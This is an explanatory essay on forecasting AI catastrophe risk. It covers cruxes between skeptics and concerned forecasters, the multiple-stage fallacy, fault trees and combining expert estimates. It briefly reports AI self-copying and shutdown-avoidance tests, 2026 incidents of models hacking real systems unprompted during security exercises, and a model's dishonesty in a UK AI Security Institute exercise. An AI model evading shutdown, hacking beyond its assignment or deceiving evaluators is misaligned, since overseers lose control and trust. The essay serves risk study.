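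The two groups were also closer on outcomes less extreme than extinction. For a wider set of disasters, which included AI halving the human population or making life miserable for most people, the concerned group gave a 35% chance by 2100 and the skeptics 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Several skeptics objected to their label, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

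Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement about extinction to four questions:

- How long will it take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would killing everyone remain difficult even for an advanced AI?
- How well would society respond to the danger?

The questions about AI's progress and goals are largely technical, so technical subquestions explain more of the disagreement here than they did between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. But builders can't settle these questions yet, because they concern systems nobody has built.

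Even the question of timing is only partly technical. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Some skeptics thought robots would lag far behind software and many important tasks would still need people. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a political decision.

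The groups also started from different assumptions. Skeptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. One participant called the skeptics' approach *default-success* and the other *default-failure*. Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues differ in the same way, and no result from a training run will settle which assumption is the better starting point.

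### Measuring what an answer would be worth

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger claim. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and they scored each one by its *value of information*, or how much a person expects to learn about the larger claim from the answer.

In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her expected estimate is the same as her current one:

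0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This has to be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If she expected to end up lower on average, she should lower her estimate now. But she can still expect to become less *uncertain*. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. At 25% it is 0.811. Once she knows whether the event happened, her uncertainty will on average be:

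0.20 × H(6.2%) + 0.80 × H(29.7%) = 0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878 = 0.769

So resolving the crux would remove, on average, 0.042 of her 0.811 bits of uncertainty, or about 5%. Finding out whether AI actually causes a catastrophe would remove all of it. The large drop from 25% to 6.2% is only 20% likely by her own estimate, and the more likely outcome would barely change her view.

Most participants' best cruxes were about this good. The median concerned participant's best crux would remove 5.3% of their uncertainty, and the median skeptic's would remove 9.5%. The best crux differed from person to person, and several popular topics scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before deploying it.

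For both groups, the best crux resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the skeptics' would not change. If the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold to 1%. Participants probably saw a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of good new evidence, rather than simply copying that person's view. It is hard to settle the debate by reporting what experts think, because the two sides defer to different experts.

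### The best shared crux

The crux that would do most to bring the groups together was the technical question of whether METR or a similar organization will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect on every possible pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the skeptic would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it doesn't, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19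 points. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each result was, the expected gap is about 21.5 points, so the best shared crux would close about 5% of their disagreement on average.

Answers to other subquestions could increase disagreement. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make it less likely, because it could show either that AI was dangerously powerful or that people could control powerful AI. The economists surveyed about growth likewise disagreed much more about AI's effects than about how capable it would become.

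### What experts and superforecasters wanted to know

The participants may have missed the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for events, usually at several successive dates, that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A *conditional tree* arranges such events as branches, with a new risk estimate at the end of each path.

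The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the most promising questions and a few others for comparison. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%. The table gives the average share of each group's uncertainty that an answer would remove.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
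|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| A developer shuts down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
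| Spending on AI is high, experts find alignment very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm, and experts from questions about the state of alignment. The last row is especially relevant to builders, who would be the first to know whether anyone had built a capable, aligned system. If nobody had done so by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimates of the risk by 1.5. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, probably because they would take it as a sign that highly capable AI didn't exist.

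The experts also expected to learn much more from later events. On average, answers to questions about 2050 to 2070 would remove 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. They seem to think that technical facts matter a great deal, but that the decisive ones won't be known for decades. Superforecasters expected to learn about as much from the earlier questions as from the later ones.

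All these percentages are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question, and one superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their risk estimate a hundredfold if it happened. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of these questions will stay open until 2030, but events have already tested some of them.

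The METR crux still appears unresolved. Anthropic found no attempts to escape oversight in the four 2026 incidents in which its models attacked real systems. If the answer to the crux is still no at the end of 2030, the concerned group's median should fall only from 25% to about 23%.

A related crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system of its own that cost at least $10 million, after the system sought power. Hacking without being told to counted as power-seeking, so the 2026 incidents arguably meet that part of the condition. But the models had been assigned security exercises, so it is debatable whether they acted on their own. Anthropic investigated them and trained newer versions that misbehaved less, which probably doesn't count as trying to disable or destroy them.

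One question in the conditional trees is whether experts or developers will conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. Anthropic has called Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute reported that no harm resulted, so the incident probably wasn't costly enough to count.

Another crux in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would, without being asked, write software that was better than itself at writing AI software, and then deploy it without permission. AI companies now rely on their models to speed up research, but the models do this at the companies' request. The second-best shared crux, by one of the measures Rosenberg and colleagues used, was whether the computing power needed for a leading result would fall a hundredfold in a single month. There is no sign of such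 a drop. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which is a much less abrupt change.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than either group expected. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. On any ordinary reading, the event has happened about four years before the deadline. But participants had said it would hardly change their minds about catastrophe. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would be 20% if the event happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics' would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

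Another question in the conditional trees was whether AI agents would buy $1 million of goods and services a year on their own, and this too has very probably happened. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI's personal agents can make purchases for subscribers who pay $20 a month. The four experts who answered the question said they would multiply their risk estimates by 1.6 on average if it happened. Probably few people now think extinction is 60% more likely because AI agents make purchases. McCaslin and colleagues had picked the question at random from those that scored low in the screening, as a check on their method, yet it came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

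### Why near-term results may matter more than these studies suggest

People may be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not affect their estimates much. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously, one from 60% to 30%. Two of the superforecasters who rated the conditional trees had raised their estimates by early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either events or thinking through scenarios could explain the increases.

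Spending longer on a question could reverse people's answers. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with growing death tolls would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median was 17%, below the group's original estimate. Some probably decided that such disasters would frighten governments into acting. If people change their minds this much about a hypothetical event, their reactions to a real one are hard to predict.

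The 5% figure also applies to one crux at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what would happen if several cruxes resolved together, but McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about the first four events in the table above. The superforecasters' average risk estimate was by then 0.94%. They would raise it to about 10% if all four events happened and lower it to about 0.3% if none did. The four events together could therefore move skeptics much further than any single event, although the superforecasters thought that combination unlikely.

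The skeptics' low estimates limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The skeptics' expected updates are small partly because of this arithmetic, and they don't show that the skeptics would ignore strong evidence.

Most importantly, the organizers of the adversarial collaboration chose people for their disagreement. They invited skeptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The conditional trees study then drew on the same skeptics and on people considered for the concerned group. People with such settled views may be the hardest to move. A layperson who puts the risk at 5% belongs to neither group. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will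 find the dangerous abilities, and would triple her estimate if it did. Learning whether METR found them would remove about 10% of her uncertainty, twice the share in the concerned participant's example.

There is still good reason not to expect too much from near-term evidence. In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, people who predicted short-run events more accurately had views of long-run risk similar to everyone else's. Koçak and colleagues found that people in public debate disagree less often about present facts, where builders know most, than about causes and forecasts.

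## Multiplying the parts back together

A person can answer every subquestion honestly and still get a wrong total when she multiplies her answers. That may be why the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises implied a lower risk than their direct estimate. Multiplication goes wrong in a few predictable ways, most of which make a catastrophe look less likely than the person thinks it is.

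### How caution adds up

Many people avoid saying 95% because it sounds overconfident. Suppose a builder thinks each of five steps is 95% likely, given the ones before. The chance of all five is then 77%. If she says 90% for each step to be cautious, the product is 59%, and if she says 80%, it is 33%. Each answer looks reasonable, so someone checking them one at a time might not notice the error.

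The more steps a chain has, the higher their probabilities must be on average to give the same overall probability. For a 90% chance overall, the steps have to average about 98% if there are six and 99.6% if there are 24.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) first assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises in his version of Carlsmith's argument, for a product of 77%. He then gave quick answers to Carlsmith's six premises, for a product of 69%. His opinion of AI hadn't changed, and he suspected that splitting the argument into premises had made even 77% too low.

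When the parts are multiplied, errors in the same direction compound, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If six factors are each 10% too low, their product is 53% of the correct value.

Caution can also make the product too high. Someone who thinks a step has a 1% chance but says 10% to avoid sounding dogmatic makes the product ten times too large.

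### Steps that share a cause

Suppose three steps all depend on a hidden factor that has a 50% chance of being present. If it is present, each step is 90% likely, and if it is absent, each is 10% likely. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and a person who treats the steps as independent gets 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct figure is almost three times as high:

P(all three) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

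The chain rule gives the same answer if she uses the right conditional probabilities. Once the first step has happened, the hidden factor is 90% likely to be present, so the second step has an 82% chance. Once both have happened, the factor is almost certainly present, and the third step has an 89% chance. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is again 36.5%. But if she adjusts only halfway from 50%, to 66% and 70%, she gets 23%.

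For AI, a hidden factor might be how suddenly capabilities improve. A sudden jump would leave builders less time to align a system, make its flaws more likely to appear after release, and give governments less time to react. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith lists such a fast takeoff and society's general incompetence among the factors most likely to link his premises. He also says he has considered raising his 40% for disempowerment, because in worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may often take over completely. Raising it to 80% would double his total.

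Some steps are linked because learning about one changes what we should expect of another, even if neither affects the other. Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. But if Yudkowsky's predictions about the early steps came true, we would have reason to trust his predictions about the later ones. Anyone estimating the later steps on the assumption that the early ones happened should therefore place more trust in whoever predicted the early ones.

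### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain gives the probability that something happens in one particular way. The full probability of catastrophe also includes the cases in which a premise is false:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(catastrophe, but some premise false)

Soares thinks developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive to deploy. Carlsmith adds that people might build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or might fail at alignment even if it is easy. He doesn't think such cases make up as much as half of the risk. If he is right, including them would less than double his 5% estimate.

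Omitted routes can matter much more than that. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog split the danger from misaligned AI into five stages and gave them probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that people could also use an obedient AI to commit a horrific act. The blogger had given misuse an 8% chance, about three times the result from his five stages. Harms also thinks the stages don't properly cover a gradual loss of power, in which people give up their influence to keep up with competitors.

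### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky groups these errors under one name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each.

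By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance implied by prediction markets was about 74%. Yudkowsky infers that the right figures for those two stages were something like 90% and 80%. He thinks Silver failed to imagine how differently he would see Trump after four victories, and adds that it is hard to update far enough on a hypothetical surprise.

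The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders knew how large Trump's victories had been and who was still running against him, not just that he had passed four stages. One surprising result also can't show that 2% was unreasonable at the start, and the Alignment Forum article accepts that a low figure might have been right in August. The example is better evidence against the 50% for the later stages than against the 2% total.

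Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that he had assumed at each step that the earlier ones had gone well. For example, if anyone could revive people by simulating their brains, computers would probably be very cheap by then, so he gave only a small chance that cost would prevent this. He accepts that it is hard to fully imagine a run of surprising successes, and treats his estimate as less reliable for that reason. But he objects that two examples can't show whether splitting usually helps or hurts.

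Kaufman's own evidence comes from business. A company can predict how many visitors to its website will buy something by estimating how many look at a product, how many of those put it in their basket and how many of those pay. He says such estimates do much better than a guess at the overall rate. However, the company can measure every step and soon learns whether its total was right, which nobody can do for the later steps of an AI catastrophe.

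Calling the method a fallacy may cause trouble. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name lets people dismiss an estimate because it has many stages, without finding a mistake in it. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, as saying that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

### Which side gets the multiplication

Soares applies the same criticism to Carlsmith. Assigning 50% to every premise gives 1.6% with six premises but 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

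The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix also came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that his figure doesn't depend on the number of steps, because he already knew his six-premise total and could have chosen numbers to match it.

Another version was about things going well. Soares thinks it doesn't help, because in it humanity survives if *any* of the premises fails. Giving each of six premises 50% would then put survival at 63 in 64, which is the same calculation restated as a chance of survival. He thinks a fairer test is a story in which several things all have to go right. He suggests that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%.

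Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three is missing. For example, a competent field might solve the problem in less than 20 years. Suppose the chance of survival in that case is 30%. The total chance of survival is then 22.5% + 0.775 × 30%, or about 46%. So a story about survival can also leave out other routes to it.

Multiplying the parts can exaggerate the danger in other ways. Harms imagines splitting the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each. This implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century, even though 99% seems cautious for a distant year such as 2093, about which we know almost nothing.

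Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report before he worked at the AI Futures Project, makes a related complaint. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will overpower people. Lifland fears that readers will overlook how many companies and governments could build such a system. If 20 of them each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous one, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

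Carlsmith agrees that it matters whether the world reaches a point where nobody deploys such systems. But he thinks a good outcome is too broad a target for his report, since it would also require estimating misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland thought the split made a low number more tempting, but he didn't think it prevented anyone from giving a high one. His own answers to the six premises come to 30%, and he expected 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

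### Why split at all

None of these criticisms shows that the chain rule is wrong, and refusing to multiply is also risky. People can miss how many things a claim requires when it is stated as a whole. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judged this as a single vivid story might overestimate its probability. Bentham's Bulldog likewise argues in his defense that people often fail to multiply when they should.

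Carlsmith concludes that some arguments really have many parts and others don't, so choosing a split that matches the subject takes judgment. He thinks the argument about AI needs about three parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time. Reasonable people can be uncertain about each for different reasons.

Listing too many routes to catastrophe can mislead as much as listing too many steps. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares later described catastrophe as something any one of several conditions could cause. This approach avoids low totals, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and readers give each a 5% chance out of politeness, the combined chance of disaster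 is 40%, even if most of the routes deserve almost nothing.

### Experiments on judging by parts

Psychologists have tested how people judge a problem that someone else has split into parts. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978 and reprinted in 2012, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The branches included a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". Some people saw the full diagram, and others saw one with branches missing.

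If the missing branches cause 40 of every 100 failures, people with the shorter diagram should put 40 more cases under "all other problems". They added far too few, and both students and experienced garage mechanics were insensitive to what was missing. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several possible reasons for this, including that unlisted causes don't come to mind.

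This makes it risky to give a builder a list of premises and ask only whether each is true. She may know of a route to catastrophe that isn't on the list, but reading the list won't remind her of it.

The way someone divides a branch matters too. In the car study, a cause seemed more important when it appeared as two branches than as one. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) found a similar pattern more generally. People give a higher probability to "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to "natural causes", although both cover the same deaths. Spelling out the alternatives to a claim also lowers the probability people give the claim.

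Tversky and Koehler tested whether the bias arises because people take a detailed description as a hint that the event is likely. They asked people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, so it gave no hint, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The bias was weaker when people judged how often something happens than when they judged its probability. It may therefore help to ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI causes a catastrophe.

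MacGregor and Armstrong studied when splitting a question into parts makes people's estimates more accurate. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, some directly and some by estimating parts and multiplying them. The table shows the typical error for seven of the quantities, where 1 is a perfect answer and 2 is too high or too low by a factor of two.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate by parts |
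|---|---|---|
| Number of American presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| American bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| American car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |

Splitting made people more accurate on five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but less accurate on three of the four smaller ones. It hurt accuracy most on the number of Argentine immigrants. People disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so splitting gave them several hard questions instead of one.

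According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting should work best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum found in *Decomposition by Causal Forces* that such conditions also matter for forecasts. Splitting reduced errors by more than half for nine data series that at least partly met their conditions, and made little difference for three that didn't.

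AI risk clearly meets the condition that the whole is hard to estimate. Some of its parts are easier, such as whether capable AI will arrive by 2070, but it is not obvious that anyone can judge disempowerment better than the risk as a whole. And if one factor, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, affects several premises, a person who misjudges it will err in the same direction on all of them. The experiment also used facts that people could have looked up, and none of the questions asked for a probability. It therefore gives only modest support to splitting AI risk, and more to splitting off the parts that someone can answer well.

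### Fault trees and event trees

For half a century, engineers have estimated the risk of catastrophes by splitting them into parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure this way. The study used two kinds of diagram.

A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backward to its causes. When several failures must all happen, engineers multiply their probabilities, and when any one is enough, they add them, with a small correction for overlap. Suppose a reactor overheats if its main and backup pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the risk rises to about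 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the flood. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11.

An *event tree* starts with the first thing to go wrong and works forward, branching each time a safety system works or fails. Carlsmith's premises are one path through such a tree, the path on which everything goes badly. A full tree also includes the other paths, whose probabilities must be estimated too. On one of them, AI arrives with strong incentives to deploy it, but alignment turns out not to be especially hard. If there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe through carelessness on that path, including it raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.7%.

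Even in nuclear engineering, people can combine the parts wrongly. *Can We Trust PSA?*, a paper on probabilistic safety assessment, found that a standard shortcut for calculating the results of these trees gives wrong answers in a significant proportion of cases.

AI is harder to analyze in this way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network. An AI system may also fail in ways that its designers never put on the diagram. The paper compares this to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

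Assessors therefore begin with a catalog of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They use it to look for hazards that a list of familiar scenarios might miss. They trace each hazard forward to the harm it could cause, and work backward from possible harms to the abilities that would enable them. The results are broad ranges, such as one spanning a factor of ten, along with a record of the assumptions behind them. This doesn't guarantee that assessors will find every route to harm, but it directly addresses the problem of missing branches.

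Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts, mostly about misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. They find that most current risk models treat their parts as independent, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But describing these links takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors make 10 pairs, Carlsmith's six premises make 15, and ten factors make 45.

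One tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors with arrows pointing to it. The hidden factor from the earlier example would have arrows to all three steps. But these networks soon require more probabilities than anyone can estimate with confidence, since a factor with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 of them.

The workshop's participants doubted that more detail is worthwhile when there is so little evidence. They expected the field to need several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions agree, people can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumptions matter. Even models that give very different totals might agree about which precaution would help most. Jackson and colleagues add that models covering only some scenarios tend to give lower bounds on the risk,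 which are unsuitable for showing that a system is safe.

### Checking a total

A layperson can apply the same ideas without special software. Before answering, she can list anything that would make several steps more likely at once and make each one a separate question. For example, Carlsmith suggests that a better analysis of Trump's chances would have asked whether he was an unusually effective campaigner.

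For AI, she might ask whether capabilities will jump suddenly. Suppose she thinks this is 30% likely, and that alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment would each have an 80% chance with a jump and a 30% chance without one. The chance of all three is then:

0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.17

If she had given each premise its average probability of 45% and multiplied, she would have got 9%.

She can also split the claim in two ways, as a story that ends in catastrophe and as one that ends in safety. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's 5% for the first and Soares's illustrative 22.5% for the second, and believes that each story would end as described. The risk is then at least 5% and at most 77.5%. The remaining 72.5% covers futures that neither story describes, and her final estimate depends mostly on how she divides it between catastrophe and safety. If she had used only one story, she could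 easily have overlooked those futures.

Finally, she can compare the product with her direct answer. Suppose she gives about 52% to each of six premises, which multiply to 2%, but her direct answer is 10%. She would have needed to give each premise about 68% to reach 10%. If 68% seems just as reasonable to her as 52%, caution probably explains the gap. If 68% seems too high for several premises, she may have been thinking of a route that the premises leave out, and she should add it.

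The direct answer isn't necessarily more accurate. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who estimated the number of car accidents directly were typically off by a factor of 93. If she can't explain the gap between the two answers, she should give both and say she can't reconcile them.

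## Taking each part from a different expert

A layperson who defers to a different expert on each subquestion has to multiply their estimates. Even if each expert reasons well, all of them might reject the result.

Suppose a builder puts the chance of rapid AI progress by 2035 at 90%, and the chance of catastrophe if that progress happens at 5%. An economist puts these chances at 10% and 50%. Suppose also that catastrophe can't happen without that progress.

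- Both numbers from the builder: 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%
- Both numbers from the economist: 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%
- Progress from the builder, consequences from the economist: 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

The two experts almost agree about the risk, at 4.5% and 5%. The layperson trusts each on their own subject and gets 45%, nine or ten times their figures. If she had asked the economist about progress and the builder about consequences, she would have got 0.5%. With two experts and two parts, the mixed totals always multiply to the same number as the experts' own totals (45% × 0.5% = 4.5% × 5%), so whenever one mixture is higher than both experts' totals, the other is lower than both.

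The same thing happens with published estimates. Combining the superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's first three premises with his own probabilities for the last three gives 10%, which is higher than both his total of 5% and theirs of 0.2%.

### Giving experts the final say

The problem is more general than these examples. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove that giving experts the final say on their own questions can conflict with respecting what everybody agrees on. Their proof covers yes-or-no judgments, and their example is a climate committee where half the members know about emissions and the other half know about how the climate responds to them.

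| | Emissions are above a critical threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the climate's response | False | True | False |

Each half of the committee settles the question it knows about, so the committee accepts the first two claims. Together these imply the third, which every member rejects.

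The theorem says that no method of combining judgments can do all of the following:

- handle any combination of judgments, as long as each person's are complete and consistent;
- give at least two people the final say on at least one proposition each;
- accept whatever everyone accepts;
- always reach consistent conclusions.

This holds whenever the propositions are *connected*. Two propositions are connected if some further judgment is consistent with a particular answer to each one separately, but not with both answers together. For example, "There will be no global warming" is consistent with high emissions and with the claim that high emissions would cause warming, but not with both. In the proof, one expert gives the first answer, another gives the second, and everyone accepts the further judgment, so the group has to accept all three, which are inconsistent.

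Consulting more people doesn't remove the conflict. Dietrich and List prove the same result for groups of experts, even if a group has the final say only when all its members agree. So a layperson who asks ten builders and ten economists could face the same conflict as one who asks two people.

*Respect for experts or respect for unanimity* (Herzberg, 2014) extends the result to probabilities. The example shows the same conflict if the economist says 45% instead of 50%. He and the builder then both put catastrophe at exactly 4.5%, but the mixture gives 40.5%. Herzberg's *Corrigendum to “Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity”* (2021), which corrects the later journal version, is also relevant to the details of the proof.

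Dietrich and List describe several ways to avoid this problem. One is for a single member of the group to adopt the experts' answers on everyone else's questions. Her judgments are then consistent and include all the experts' verdicts, so the whole group cannot agree on anything that contradicts those verdicts. For example, if the builder adopted the economist's 50%, her total would be 45%, and the two would no longer both arrive at about 5%.

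It can also be enough for one member to have no opinion that could clash with the others' answers. A builder who puts progress at 90% and declines to estimate the rest has no overall estimate that the mixture could contradict. This may be the more realistic solution for AI, since Ballantyne already advises experts to stay within their fields.

The conflict also disappears if the experts' questions are unrelated, but that doesn't help here, because the subquestions of one claim are connected through the claim itself. Where the conflict remains, either the experts have to give way on their own questions or the group has to give way on what it agrees about. Dietrich and List leave open which choice gets closer to the truth, which they say depends on how competent people are on each question and on whether their judgments are independent.

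### Whether to believe the 45%

The case for 45% is that the experts agree by accident. The builder has never studied how governments and markets absorb shocks, and the economist has never trained a model, so her 5% for catastrophe and his 10% for rapid progress are both guesses. Each guess happens to pull that expert's total down to about 5%. If they accepted each other's evidence, both would reach the 45% that the layperson gets by taking from each expert the estimate they know most about.

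This is a good argument if both experts really are ignorant outside their own part. It fails if the economist's two answers depend on each other. Suppose he expects regulators to slow AI down. He then thinks that if rapid progress happened anyway, there would be a 90% chance that regulation had collapsed. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 55% if it has collapsed and 5% if it hasn't:

0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5% = 50%

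The builder expects rapid progress with regulation in place, and gives only a 10% chance that it will have collapsed. If she is right about that, the economist's own figures imply a much lower risk:

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

The total is then 0.9 × 10%, or 9%. The 45% came from combining the builder's confidence in rapid progress with the economist's assumption that such progress would be a sign of political failure. Neither expert may be the right person to judge whether regulation would hold, so the layperson has a new subquestion and should probably take it to someone who studies regulation.

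The experts may also mean different things by "rapid progress". The builder might have in mind AI that writes most software, and the economist AI that replaces most workers. If the builder gives the second kind a 20% chance, the economist's 50% applies only to that 20% and adds 10 percentage points to the total. The remaining risk comes from weaker AI, which the economist hasn't been thinking about. Even Karger and colleagues' written scenarios didn't fully prevent such differences in meaning.

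The economist may also know something about progress, since it depends partly on investment. His 10% could be too low and still reflect information that her 90% doesn't.

Statisticians have set out conditions for legitimately combining the judgments of separate expert panels. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) names two. *Prior panel independence* means, roughly, that learning the answer to one panel's questions would not change what we expect about another's. *Separable likelihood* means that the evidence can be divided into pieces that each bear on only one panel's questions. Evidence about AI risk often fails the second condition. If an AI system evaded its developer's controls for a week, we would learn something about both how capable AI is and how well institutions respond.

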